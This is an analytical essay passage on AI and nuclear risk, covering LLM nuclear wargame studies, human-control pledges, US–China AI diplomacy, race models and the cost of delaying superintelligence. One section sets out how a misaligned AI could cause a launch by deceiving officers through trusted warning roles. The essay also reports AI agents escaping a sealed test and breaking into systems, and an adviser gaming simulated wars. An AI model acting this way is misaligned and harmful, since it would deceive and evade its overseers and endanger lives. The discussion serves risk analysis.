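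In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose from a list of 30 actions, and the action didn't have to match the stated intention. Payne numbered the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of them.

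He counted nuclear use when either side reached 450, a limited strike on a military target, or anything higher. By that count 95% of the games, or 20 out of 21, involved nuclear use. The figures for each model's 14 games were lower:

| Model | Reached 450 or higher | Reached 850 or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
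| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

But two of the rungs above 450 are only threats, one against the enemy's cities (850) and the other a final warning (950). Payne mentions three such threats that came before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games and nobody later fired a nuclear weapon in any of them, the weapons would have been used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes models "threatening nuclear strikes" in 95% of scenarios, which is a different claim from the paper's.

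The rules also encouraged escalation. The side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities earned their full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. The scoring that Payne describes covers territory and military losses but not civilian deaths. In one briefing, both sides read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The game also included accidents, which gave any nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of moving up by one to three rungs. Two of the three all-out attacks happened this way after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower rung, while Gemini chose the third deliberately.

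A person trying to win under these rules might well use nuclear weapons too, and the tournament had no human players for comparison, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of how often AI would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. But the rules probably don't fully explain the models' willingness to use battlefield nuclear weapons. Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

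Two other results may matter more to anyone who wants advice from AI. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be just a threat, the other de-escalated 25% of the time. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported the 25% figure as the response to nuclear use, but the rate after an action at 450 or above was 18%.

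GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when it had a deadline. It reached 450 in only one of its six open-ended games, but in all eight games that ended at a fixed turn. Testers who had tried only the open-ended games would have considered it restrained. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure was the cause, but a real nuclear crisis would involve a lot of time pressure.

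Leo Keay, who builds on the King's work, thinks such abstract games are a poor guide to real escalation. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, he describes running hundreds of simulations of more specific conflicts, including one over Taiwan in 2030. He gave the model military doctrine and past cases and made it weigh escalation against restraint. A side usually turned to nuclear weapons when it was facing defeat in the war but not the loss of its country, and nuclear use usually stayed limited. He found the same pattern in exercises with people, which gives the results some support, though the model had learned partly from such exercises.

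### Whether a government would hand over the decision

Singer mainly objects that these studies test something no government will do. He argues that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, won't give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, one man has the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI project requests published by the Chinese armed forces found none about nuclear decisions. Armed forces want AI to find moving targets in conventional wars, while most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

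Payne would agree about the launch itself, since he writes that nobody proposes giving nuclear decisions to language models. The history is less reassuring than Singer suggests. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. This supports Singer, because even frightened leaders kept people in the chain. But a government could reconsider if its leaders feared dying in the first ten minutes of a war, because they would have a reason to arrange the response beforehand.

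Singer believes the real danger is human misjudgment, which AI makes more likely through arms racing, confusion and speed. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads to the American 3,700, but he doubts either government would tolerate being that far behind in AI. Each is therefore likely to treat the other's progress as an emergency.

Singer's title, which says that AI won't start a nuclear war but humans might, separates the two too sharply. If a president launched because an AI system had reported an attack, a human would have started the war and AI would still have caused it. A president with ten minutes to decide has almost no independent way to judge whether missiles are in the air, and has to rely on the warning system. This weakens Singer's reply that leaders wouldn't blindly follow a machine against their own judgment.

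### Promises of human control

The United States said in its 2022 nuclear policy that it would keep a human "in the loop" for any use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments, and in May 2024 the American official Paul Dean asked Russia and China to do the same, according to OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (2024). In November that year, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia wasn't part of the agreement. Scharre and Depp, who had called for such an agreement, consider it a valuable first step.

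Congress then put the principle into the defence act for 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the section makes it American policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards or the checks on whether an order is genuine, and that the president's decision must require "positive human actions". Encode, an advocacy group that helped write the section, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

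So these commitments cover the decision, where governments were least likely to use AI, and leave out most of the warning and advice that shape it. Singer similarly says that Biden and Xi found it easy to rule out something neither would have considered. The promise still has some value, because a future leader who wanted a more automatic system would have to break it.

Governments also haven't agreed on what the promise means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that there is no shared definition of "human control" or "human in the loop". Under some definitions, an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is in the loop. A rival also couldn't easily check whether a country was keeping the promise, because an inspector would need to see that country's most secret software. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*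 therefore puts more weight on limits that each state sets for itself.

Some proposals don't depend on inspecting anyone's software. Arms Control Today recommends that nuclear states abandon plans that require immediate retaliation, which would give leaders time to find out that an alarm was false, whatever its cause. It also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

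### Whether a misaligned AI could use the arsenals

A misaligned AI would not have to build nuclear weapons, since states already have more than 12,000 warheads. Without those warheads, it would need people or factories to produce something just as destructive, which would take time and might reveal its plans.

An AI would find it hard to get nuclear weapons fired, because launching one takes valid codes and, in most systems, physical action by several people. The networks that carry launch orders are separate from the public internet, and some states keep many warheads apart from their missiles. Network separation can fail. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that weren't online, and OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly sealed test in July 2026. But Stuxnet only had to break machines, while a launch would require crews to believe an order and carry it out.

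Deceiving people is therefore a more plausible way for an AI system to cause a nuclear launch than controlling the weapons directly. If people already trusted the system to interpret warnings or draft advice, it might persuade them that an attack had begun, and keeping a human in charge of the launch wouldn't prevent that. The system would still have to fool officers who could consult other sources, which is a strong reason not to let one model process all those sources.

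An AI would also need a motive to start a nuclear war. If it still depended on people, it would have a reason to avoid one, but if it no longer needed them, it might want to cripple the governments that could stop it.

The harm could also come from a system with no hostile aim. If developers trained an AI adviser to win simulated wars, it might recommend escalation because escalation won the simulations, much as the racing agent collected points without finishing the race. Its advice might look excellent in every exercise, and officers would have no real nuclear war to test it against.

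## Judge how present conflicts between states change the risk

Officers are more likely to believe a false alarm of a nuclear attack when their country is close to war with the supposed attacker. Hostility between governments can also make AI development less careful, because a developer who fears losing to a rival has a reason to cut corners. But hostile governments also guard their technology better, and fear of each other sometimes leads them to make agreements.

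### Arsenals and wars in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, ending its cap of 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on each side. Its inspections had already stopped at the start of the covid pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda* puts the US and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 warheads each, including retired ones, and China's at more than 600. In 2025 the Pentagon projected that China would have 1,000 by the end of the decade (Ozimek 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). American planners see this growth as a threat, but it could also ease China's fear of an American lead in AI, because more of its warheads would survive an attack. An attack that destroyed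 99% of China's warheads would leave 6 out of 600, or 10 out of 1,000.

Russia's war in Ukraine is almost five years old. The United States and Israel have been at war with Iran since about the end of February, and CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* mentions reports that China has given Iran intelligence for attacks on American troops. The United States has given Ukraine intelligence to use against Russian forces. In both wars, one nuclear power may be helping another country kill a rival nuclear power's soldiers. This gives the nuclear powers practice at tolerating provocation, but also many chances to misjudge it.

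On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), the text they agreed on, reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it sets no limits and doesn't mention AI. The phrase by itself is a poor guide to what will follow. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev adopted it jointly in 1985, two years before they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Russia and four other nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

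Trump wants China in any new treaty, while China says the United States and Russia must first make substantial cuts to their nuclear arsenals, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Trump called giving up warheads "hard to do psychologically", according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump says deal on denuclearisation ‘hard to do psychologically’*. Xi's proposal for a crisis-communication system among the three powers has better prospects because no country would have to give up weapons.

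### Chips and the AI talks

The best AI chip that American companies may sell to China, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200, which is a step behind Nvidia's best. Chinese firms could get around this limit by renting better chips in other countries, so the US government tightened the rules on 16 November. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies headquartered outside the United States now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. China threatened countermeasures.

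Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) say that more controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. The small number of orders fits that view, but it could also mean that Chinese firms prefer to rent better chips abroad.

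Talks on AI have continued alongside this dispute. In May Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a further exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". The Hugging Face attack can't have prompted the talks, because it came two months after the first agreement, but it may have helped to produce the incident channel.

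Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, after the Shenzhen meetings, he instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

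This agreement would go well beyond the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and did not mention military limits. So far the agreement rests on one American official's description of a conversation, and neither government has said how anyone would monitor it.

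### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of how rivalry affects safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team has a capability, c, between 0 and some maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1.
3. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
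4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. A team scores its own safe victory as 1, a disaster as 0, and a rival's safe victory as 1 − e.

A team with an enmity (e) of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.6. Each team therefore values a safe victory by the other at 0.4. If A chose full safety, its total would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and B could beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7. B would do so because its expected payoff would be almost 0.7, compared with 0.4 if it let A win.

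A can prevent this by cutting its own safety until B no longer gains from overtaking. When A's safety is s, B has to go just below s − 0.3 to win, which gives it a score of about s − 0.3. If B stays behind, it scores 0.4 × s. The two are equal when s is 0.5. A therefore chooses 0.5 and wins, with an even chance of disaster. In general, the most safety a leader can afford is

safety = lead / enmity,

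up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is whatever remains:

| Enmity | Disaster with a lead of 0.3 | Disaster with a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 83% |
| 1 | 70% | 90% |

In this model, a large lead protects everyone, but only because the leader uses it to take more care over safety. Halving the enmity between two teams lets the leader choose twice the level of safety, as doubling its lead would.

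### More teams and more knowledge

Now suppose no team knows any capability, not even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and each extra victory is worth e × s more to it than a rival's victory would have been. The cost is that its AI is less safe by x in the races it wins, which is 1 race in n if there are n similar teams. The gain and the cost balance when

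safety = μ / (n × e).

If capabilities range up to 1 and enmity is 0.6, two teams choose a safety of 0.83, which leaves a 17% chance of disaster. Four teams choose 0.42, which raises the chance to 58%. If capabilities ranged up to 2, the four teams would choose 0.83, because differences in skill would then matter more relative to cutting corners. This matches the finding in the abstract of *Racing to the precipice* that extra teams and extra enmity are most dangerous when taking risks matters more than skill.

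Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information also raises the risk. The same rules give these chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have:

| | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability up to 1, enmity 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| Capability up to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

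In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is behind can win only by taking big risks, and a team that knows its rival is close behind can't do much safety work without risking its lead. But AI companies already know roughly how capable their own systems are, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Learning about the rival lowers the risk in the first row and raises it in the second. The model therefore isn't a general argument against the United States and China telling each other about their progress.

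### Assumptions that critics reject

Armstrong described the paper in *AI arms race*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter objected that developers have to make AI safe in some respects for it to work at all. The objection holds for ordinary reliability, since few customers want a system that ignores instructions. But it applies less to a rare failure that appears only once a system is powerful enough to cause a disaster, because the system could sell well until then.

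Armstrong also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a different model, in which taking precautions uses resources and slows a team down, and the risk falls only on a team that skips them. This fits a company ruined by its own faulty product. Loss of control over a superintelligence would harm careful and careless teams alike, so Armstrong's assumption fits that case better.

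The race also happens only once, so no team can slow down on condition that the others do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. They race indefinitely when the risk is low and don't race when it is high. Hiding capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain in this model, presumably because neither firm can see whether the other is holding back. The newer model is a better description of two governments that are already negotiating, and it supports sharing information.

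People can change enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues also treat as fixed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to a company's advance promise to share part of any enormous profits from AI. Such a promise would make losing the race less bad, which would lower enmity and let competitors take more care over safety. Governments could also promise to share medical discoveries. A promise not to use superintelligence against the loser would matter more but be harder to believe.

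*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes more hostility than Armstrong does. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and finds that both countries cut safety to the lowest level they can. The formula has no term for a disaster, on the grounds that a stronger rival is an immediate threat while misalignment is a future one. Some officials may well think like this. But a country that places no value on avoiding disaster will obviously neglect safety, so the result adds little to the assumption.

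### How hostility adds to the danger

Racing leaves less time for safety research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and that it would encourage secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks. Secrecy also means that fewer outsiders can find a developer's mistakes, just as it limited who could check the Manhattan Project's calculation of whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

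Hostility can also increase the number of teams. A country that can't rely on buying American chips or using American models has a reason to develop its own. Xi has offered BRICS countries an alternative to Western systems, built on open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The race model predicts more danger if this leads to several new companies at the frontier. If many countries instead use models well behind the frontier, loss of control becomes no more likely, though misuse might.

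Armed forces that expect a war have more reason to adopt AI before they understand its faults. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that nobody has worked out enough concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without them, it is hard to judge how much a general promise of human involvement would reduce the danger.

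Distrust also makes any limit harder to verify, because a government that fears attack won't want a rival's inspectors inside its data centres.

### How hostility might reduce it

In the race model, export controls increase the leader's lead by slowing the follower, but they may also increase enmity, and the leader's safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity. If controls widen the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and raise enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.44. If enmity rises only to 0.7, safety increases to 0.57. The controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity, and nobody has measured either effect for the chip rules.

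The effect on the lead could also be temporary. If the controls push China into building a good chip industry sooner, they would give the United States a few years of advantage and then leave it without its main means of pressure. Trump has suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best. That prospect would give Chinese buyers some reason to wait instead of buying Chinese chips.

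Fear of foreign spies gives companies a reason to guard their model weights, which also protects the weights from terrorists and criminals. Good security is one of the few benefits of rivalry that doesn't depend on who is ahead. But the same barriers can keep out independent safety researchers unless companies arrange access for some of them.

### What hostile powers have agreed before

The remaining hope is that fear will make rivals negotiate, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters had taken about half a day to reach Kennedy, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect Washington and Moscow by teletype. In August they signed the partial test ban with Britain. Negotiations had stalled because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections of underground tests a year and the Soviets offered no more than three. The negotiators solved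 this by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, since each side could detect all other tests from outside its rival's territory.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and the number of warheads in the world roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. An AI agreement modeled on the treaty would therefore probably make competition safer, but it would not necessarily reduce it.

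The Vietnam War shows that governments can agree to limit their weapons while they are on opposite sides of a war. On 8 May 1972 President Nixon announced that the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming. Eighteen days later, in Moscow, he and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. But they couldn't count the warheads inside a missile this way, and both countries went on to fit more warheads to each one.

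Hostility has also stopped negotiations. The United States postponed those same arms talks for more than a year after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. The US Senate never approved the next agreement on long-range weapons, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after signing it. Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 is the latest example. Nixon's visit to Moscow shows that rivals can keep negotiating during a war, but they usually don't.

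These cases suggest which parts of the US–China agenda could succeed. One is an incident channel, which needs no verification. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese bank in July instead of Hugging Face, Chinese officials would have needed to learn quickly that the American government hadn't ordered it. A message from Washington wouldn't have proved that, but it would have given them an explanation to check before they responded. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues, with good reason, that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

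A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be much harder to verify than a count of missile launchers. Limits on training runs fall in between, since satellites can show where a data centre is but not what its chips are doing.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Rivals can also help each other without limiting their weapons. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton described permissive action links, the electronic locks on American warheads, in a public speech. He hoped the Soviets would hear about them and build their own.

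The United States has been less willing to share the locks themselves. In the 1990s it declined to give China the technology because it feared revealing too much about its own warheads. After 2001 it spent nearly $100 million on training, fences and detectors for Pakistan's arsenal but withheld the locks for the same reason. These decisions fit the finding in Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation that sharing more complex technology takes more trust. McNaughton could explain the idea of a lock in a speech, but fitting one to a warhead requires knowing how the warhead works.

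The AI equivalent of McNaughton's speech would be a description of a type of safety test. Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods, which would mostly involve such descriptions and shouldn't need much trust, but companies already publish many of these methods. Governments would add more by sharing their secret tests, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but a rival could learn about the pathogen from the questions.

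A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better product or weapon, whereas a nuclear lock doesn't make a warhead more destructive. If the LessWrong commenter was right that safety helps AI work, some safety research would strengthen a rival that received it. Methods for detecting deception or stopping an escaped system are probably easier to share, because they add less to what the system can do for its owner.

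### The case for détente

Détente was the easing of Cold War tension in the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals but talked regularly and accepted some limits. Advocates of a similar policy on AI can argue that it reduces enmity directly, while racing to stay ahead tends to increase it. The policy wouldn't require the two countries to trust each other in general, since Nixon pursued détente without trusting Brezhnev.

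People who argue against racing also have to answer the objection that China will race whatever the United States does. *Against racing to AGI* replies that no government is certain to race, and that each is much less likely to if the other holds back. It argues that no real race was under way in 2025, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, talent still moved between countries, and many leading models had public weights. That evidence is weaker now that the American government has launched the Genesis Mission and extended its chip controls. But Xi still promotes open-source AI, which suggests he doesn't think he is in a race for sole possession of a decisive weapon. He may instead be promoting it because China is behind and he wants to reduce the value of the American lead.

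The weakest point is still that neither country could easily tell whether the other had secretly kept racing. This is a reason to begin with measures that leave a country little worse off if the other side cheats, such as the incident channel and the exchange of tests. The negotiators also need to agree on what their terms mean. After the Beijing summit in May, both governments announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but they defined it differently, as Liu (2026) shows in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

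### The case for staying ahead

Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. People who worry about loss of control can add, from the race model, that a leader can be careful only if its margin is large. They can also point out that it would be worse for the less careful country to win. Whether the United States is the more careful country is open to dispute. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he would not allow "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, while Xi has said that it must develop under human control. These statements don't show what either country's laboratories do.

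The argument for keeping a lead fails if the leader doesn't use it to slow down when necessary. If Bessent is right that China's chip industry is many years behind, American companies should already have room to slow down when a system behaves badly. OpenAI did this when it paused training after its agents' break-ins. But a government that treats every pause as help to China will discourage companies from pausing again.

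American companies also race against each other, and the relevant lead in the model is the one over the closest rival. Two American companies presumably have low enmity, since neither expects the other to conquer it, but the gap between them can be very small. With an enmity of 0.2 and a lead of 0.02, the leader can raise safety only to 0.1. With an enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.4, as in the race with China after export controls, it could raise safety to 0.44. On these invented numbers, the race between American companies is more dangerous. A lead over China would then improve safety only if the American government also stopped its own companies from undercutting each other on safety.

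The two policies are more compatible than their supporters often suggest. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries, and in the same period the United States signed all its arms control treaties with the Soviet Union. The American government is now trying something similar by tightening chip controls in the same week as a summit. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapses but the incident channel stays open, that will be better evidence that the two governments can separate AI safety from their other quarrels than any declaration would be.

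## Ask whether nuclear danger is a reason to hurry or delay AI

If the United States and China agreed to hold back superintelligence for ten years, the world would spend those ten years exposed to nuclear war. Some people who fear nuclear weapons more than AI want developers to hurry because they think a safe superintelligence could end the nuclear danger. To judge their argument, we need to know how much nuclear risk builds up during a delay and how much safer the delay makes AI.

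### State risk and transition risk

Nuclear war is a state risk, which builds up with every year of delay, while loss of control over the first superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, which people face once. Nick Bostrom drew the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, where he called the second kind "step risk", and "transition risk" is Ord's term for it.

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains how the distinction between state and transition risks affects timing. People facing a state risk have a reason to leave the dangerous condition as soon as they can, but a transition risk gives them no general reason to go early or late. They have to ask whether waiting would make the particular transition safer.

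In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without surgery carries a small risk of death, and the operation carries a large one, but a more skilful surgeon may become available later. He prefers this comparison to the common one with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe.

### AI as a way out of the nuclear age

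Macias (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, argues that the danger of nuclear war is a reason to hurry AI. He thinks that financial, ecological and political crises would rarely threaten civilisation alone, but they make war more likely, and a war can turn nuclear. In his view, trade, prosperity and shared leadership slowly reduced that danger for 25 years after the Cold War. Then Xi took personal control of China and Russia invaded Ukraine. Macias concludes that this gradual approach is too unreliable and that people should "recklessly gamble for resurrection". He expects a superhuman AI to find political solutions that people can't, and to win their trust because it belongs to no nation.

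One reader replied that another decade of nuclear risk would be worth accepting in exchange for another decade of research on controlling AI. We can test that claim with simple arithmetic.

### Ten years of delay

Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 over a century, so delaying AI by ten years would add about 0.01 percentage points of nuclear risk. He put the risk from AI at 10%. Suppose ten more years of safety research would cut that by a tenth, to 9%. The delay would then reduce AI risk by one percentage point, about a hundred times the nuclear risk it added.

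Ord's nuclear figure may be too low. Suppose instead that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, close to the estimates from the historical record, and that one such war in a hundred ends civilisation for good. The chance of at least one war in ten years is about 9.6%, so the delay would add roughly 0.1 percentage points of risk. It would still remove ten times as much risk as it added.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gets an even more lopsided result. He guesses that each year of research would cut AI risk by one percentage point, while nuclear war, climate change and all the other state risks together add 0.003 points a year. He assumes that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about fifty years to solve the problem. Both numbers are very uncertain, but delay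 would still reduce total risk even if he overestimated the benefit of research a hundredfold.

To reverse the result, Macias would need about one nuclear war in ten to end civilisation for good. He conceded in the discussion that a nuclear war wouldn't kill everybody, but he worried that only military dictatorships would survive it and that they would fight again before anyone had recovered. A critic asked why this should happen when Europe and China had recovered from the wars of the twentieth century. Macias answered that the collapse was too obvious to need an argument. It isn't obvious, but the critic's examples are weak evidence against it because none of those wars cut off food and electricity across whole continents.

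Macias's better argument, in the same discussion, is that the survivors might build superintelligence themselves, for military purposes and with little care. If any nuclear war raised the later risk from AI by ten percentage points, a 9.6% chance of war during the delay would add almost one point to that risk and cancel nearly all of the delay's benefit. But a limited war between India and Pakistan would probably have a much smaller effect. If only a war between the United States and Russia raised the risk by ten points, and the chance of one was Rethink Priorities' 0.38% a year, the increase would be a little under 0.4 points. Such a war might also destroy the industry that makes AI chips, which would give the survivors more time.

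### Counting deaths instead

So far, we have given no weight to a nuclear war that kills five billion people unless civilisation never recovers. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would count deaths instead.

At 0.38% a year, the chance of a war between the United States and Russia within ten years is about 3.7%. In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, about 5.4 billion people die, mostly of hunger. Multiplying the two gives an average of 200 million deaths. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 1% of 8.2 billion people, or 82 million.

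| Measure | Nuclear cost of a ten-year delay | Saving from safer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, Ord's nuclear estimate | 0.01 points | 1 point |
| Existential risk, higher nuclear estimate | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| Average deaths, with nuclear famine | 200 million | 82 million |
| Average deaths, blast and fire only | 13 million | 82 million |

The answer changes in the third row and changes back in the fourth. The two harms are equal if the average war between the United States and Russia would kill about 2.2 billion people. Whether it would kill that many depends on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which researchers still dispute, and on whether the war would be as large as the worst one modelled.

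Both death counts leave out everyone not yet born. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, while the survivors of a nuclear war could have descendants. Someone who gives much weight to future people should therefore use the first two rows.

### The break-even point

For existential risk, we can work out exactly when waiting stops being worthwhile. Let h be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from everything a safe superintelligence would prevent. Let g be the proportion by which another year of research raises the chance that the AI is safe. Waiting one year multiplies humanity's chance of coming through by (1 − h) × (1 + g). For small numbers, this is above 1 when

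g > h.

In the ten-year example, the chance that the AI is safe rises from 90% to 91%, a relative improvement of about 0.11% a year. Waiting is therefore worthwhile unless h is above 0.11% a year, or about 10% a century. Nuclear war alone contributes 0.001% a year on Ord's estimate and 0.01% on the higher estimate.

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, uses this condition to find how much AI risk is worth accepting. Suppose that research removes a fixed share, r, of the remaining AI risk, a, each year. The chance that the AI is safe, 1 − a, then rises by r × a, so g is r × a / (1 − a). Setting this equal to h gives

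a = h / (h + r).

Above that level of risk, people should wait, and below it they should go ahead. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives these limits:

| What h measures | h per year | Highest AI risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear existential risk, Ord | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear existential risk, higher estimate | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| All existential risk in Binder's example | 0.1% | 1% |
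| A government's fear for its own country | 1% | 9% |
| An average person's chance of dying | 2.5% | 20% |

With the higher nuclear estimate and a starting AI risk of 10%, people would wait about 44 years. Research might well slow before then, and the limit would rise as it slowed.

The fourth row helps explain why a race is dangerous. Binder points out that a government threatened with nuclear war cares about its own survival, so it will accept a larger gamble than is good for humanity. Arms control could therefore make AI safer, because a government that feared attack less could wait longer.

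The last row is close to Bostrom's argument. He counts only people alive now, 170,000 of whom die every day, which adds up to about 620 million over ten years. He supposes that a safe superintelligence would let everyone stay as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a life expectancy of 1,400 years instead of the 40 that an average person has left. Launching at once then beats never launching if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

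which holds for any risk below about 97%. But waiting is also possible, and Bostrom's own formula for that choice gives a much lower limit. If research removed a tenth of the risk each year, people should go ahead at once only if the risk was below about 19%. Starting from 50%, they should wait about nine years.

Bostrom's argument for speed therefore depends mainly on disease and old age, and would hardly change if nobody had nuclear weapons. It also depends on how people value very long lives. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He therefore gives later years less weight, which makes the best delay somewhat longer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a sufficiently risk-averse planner would tolerate very little existential risk for any amount of economic growth.

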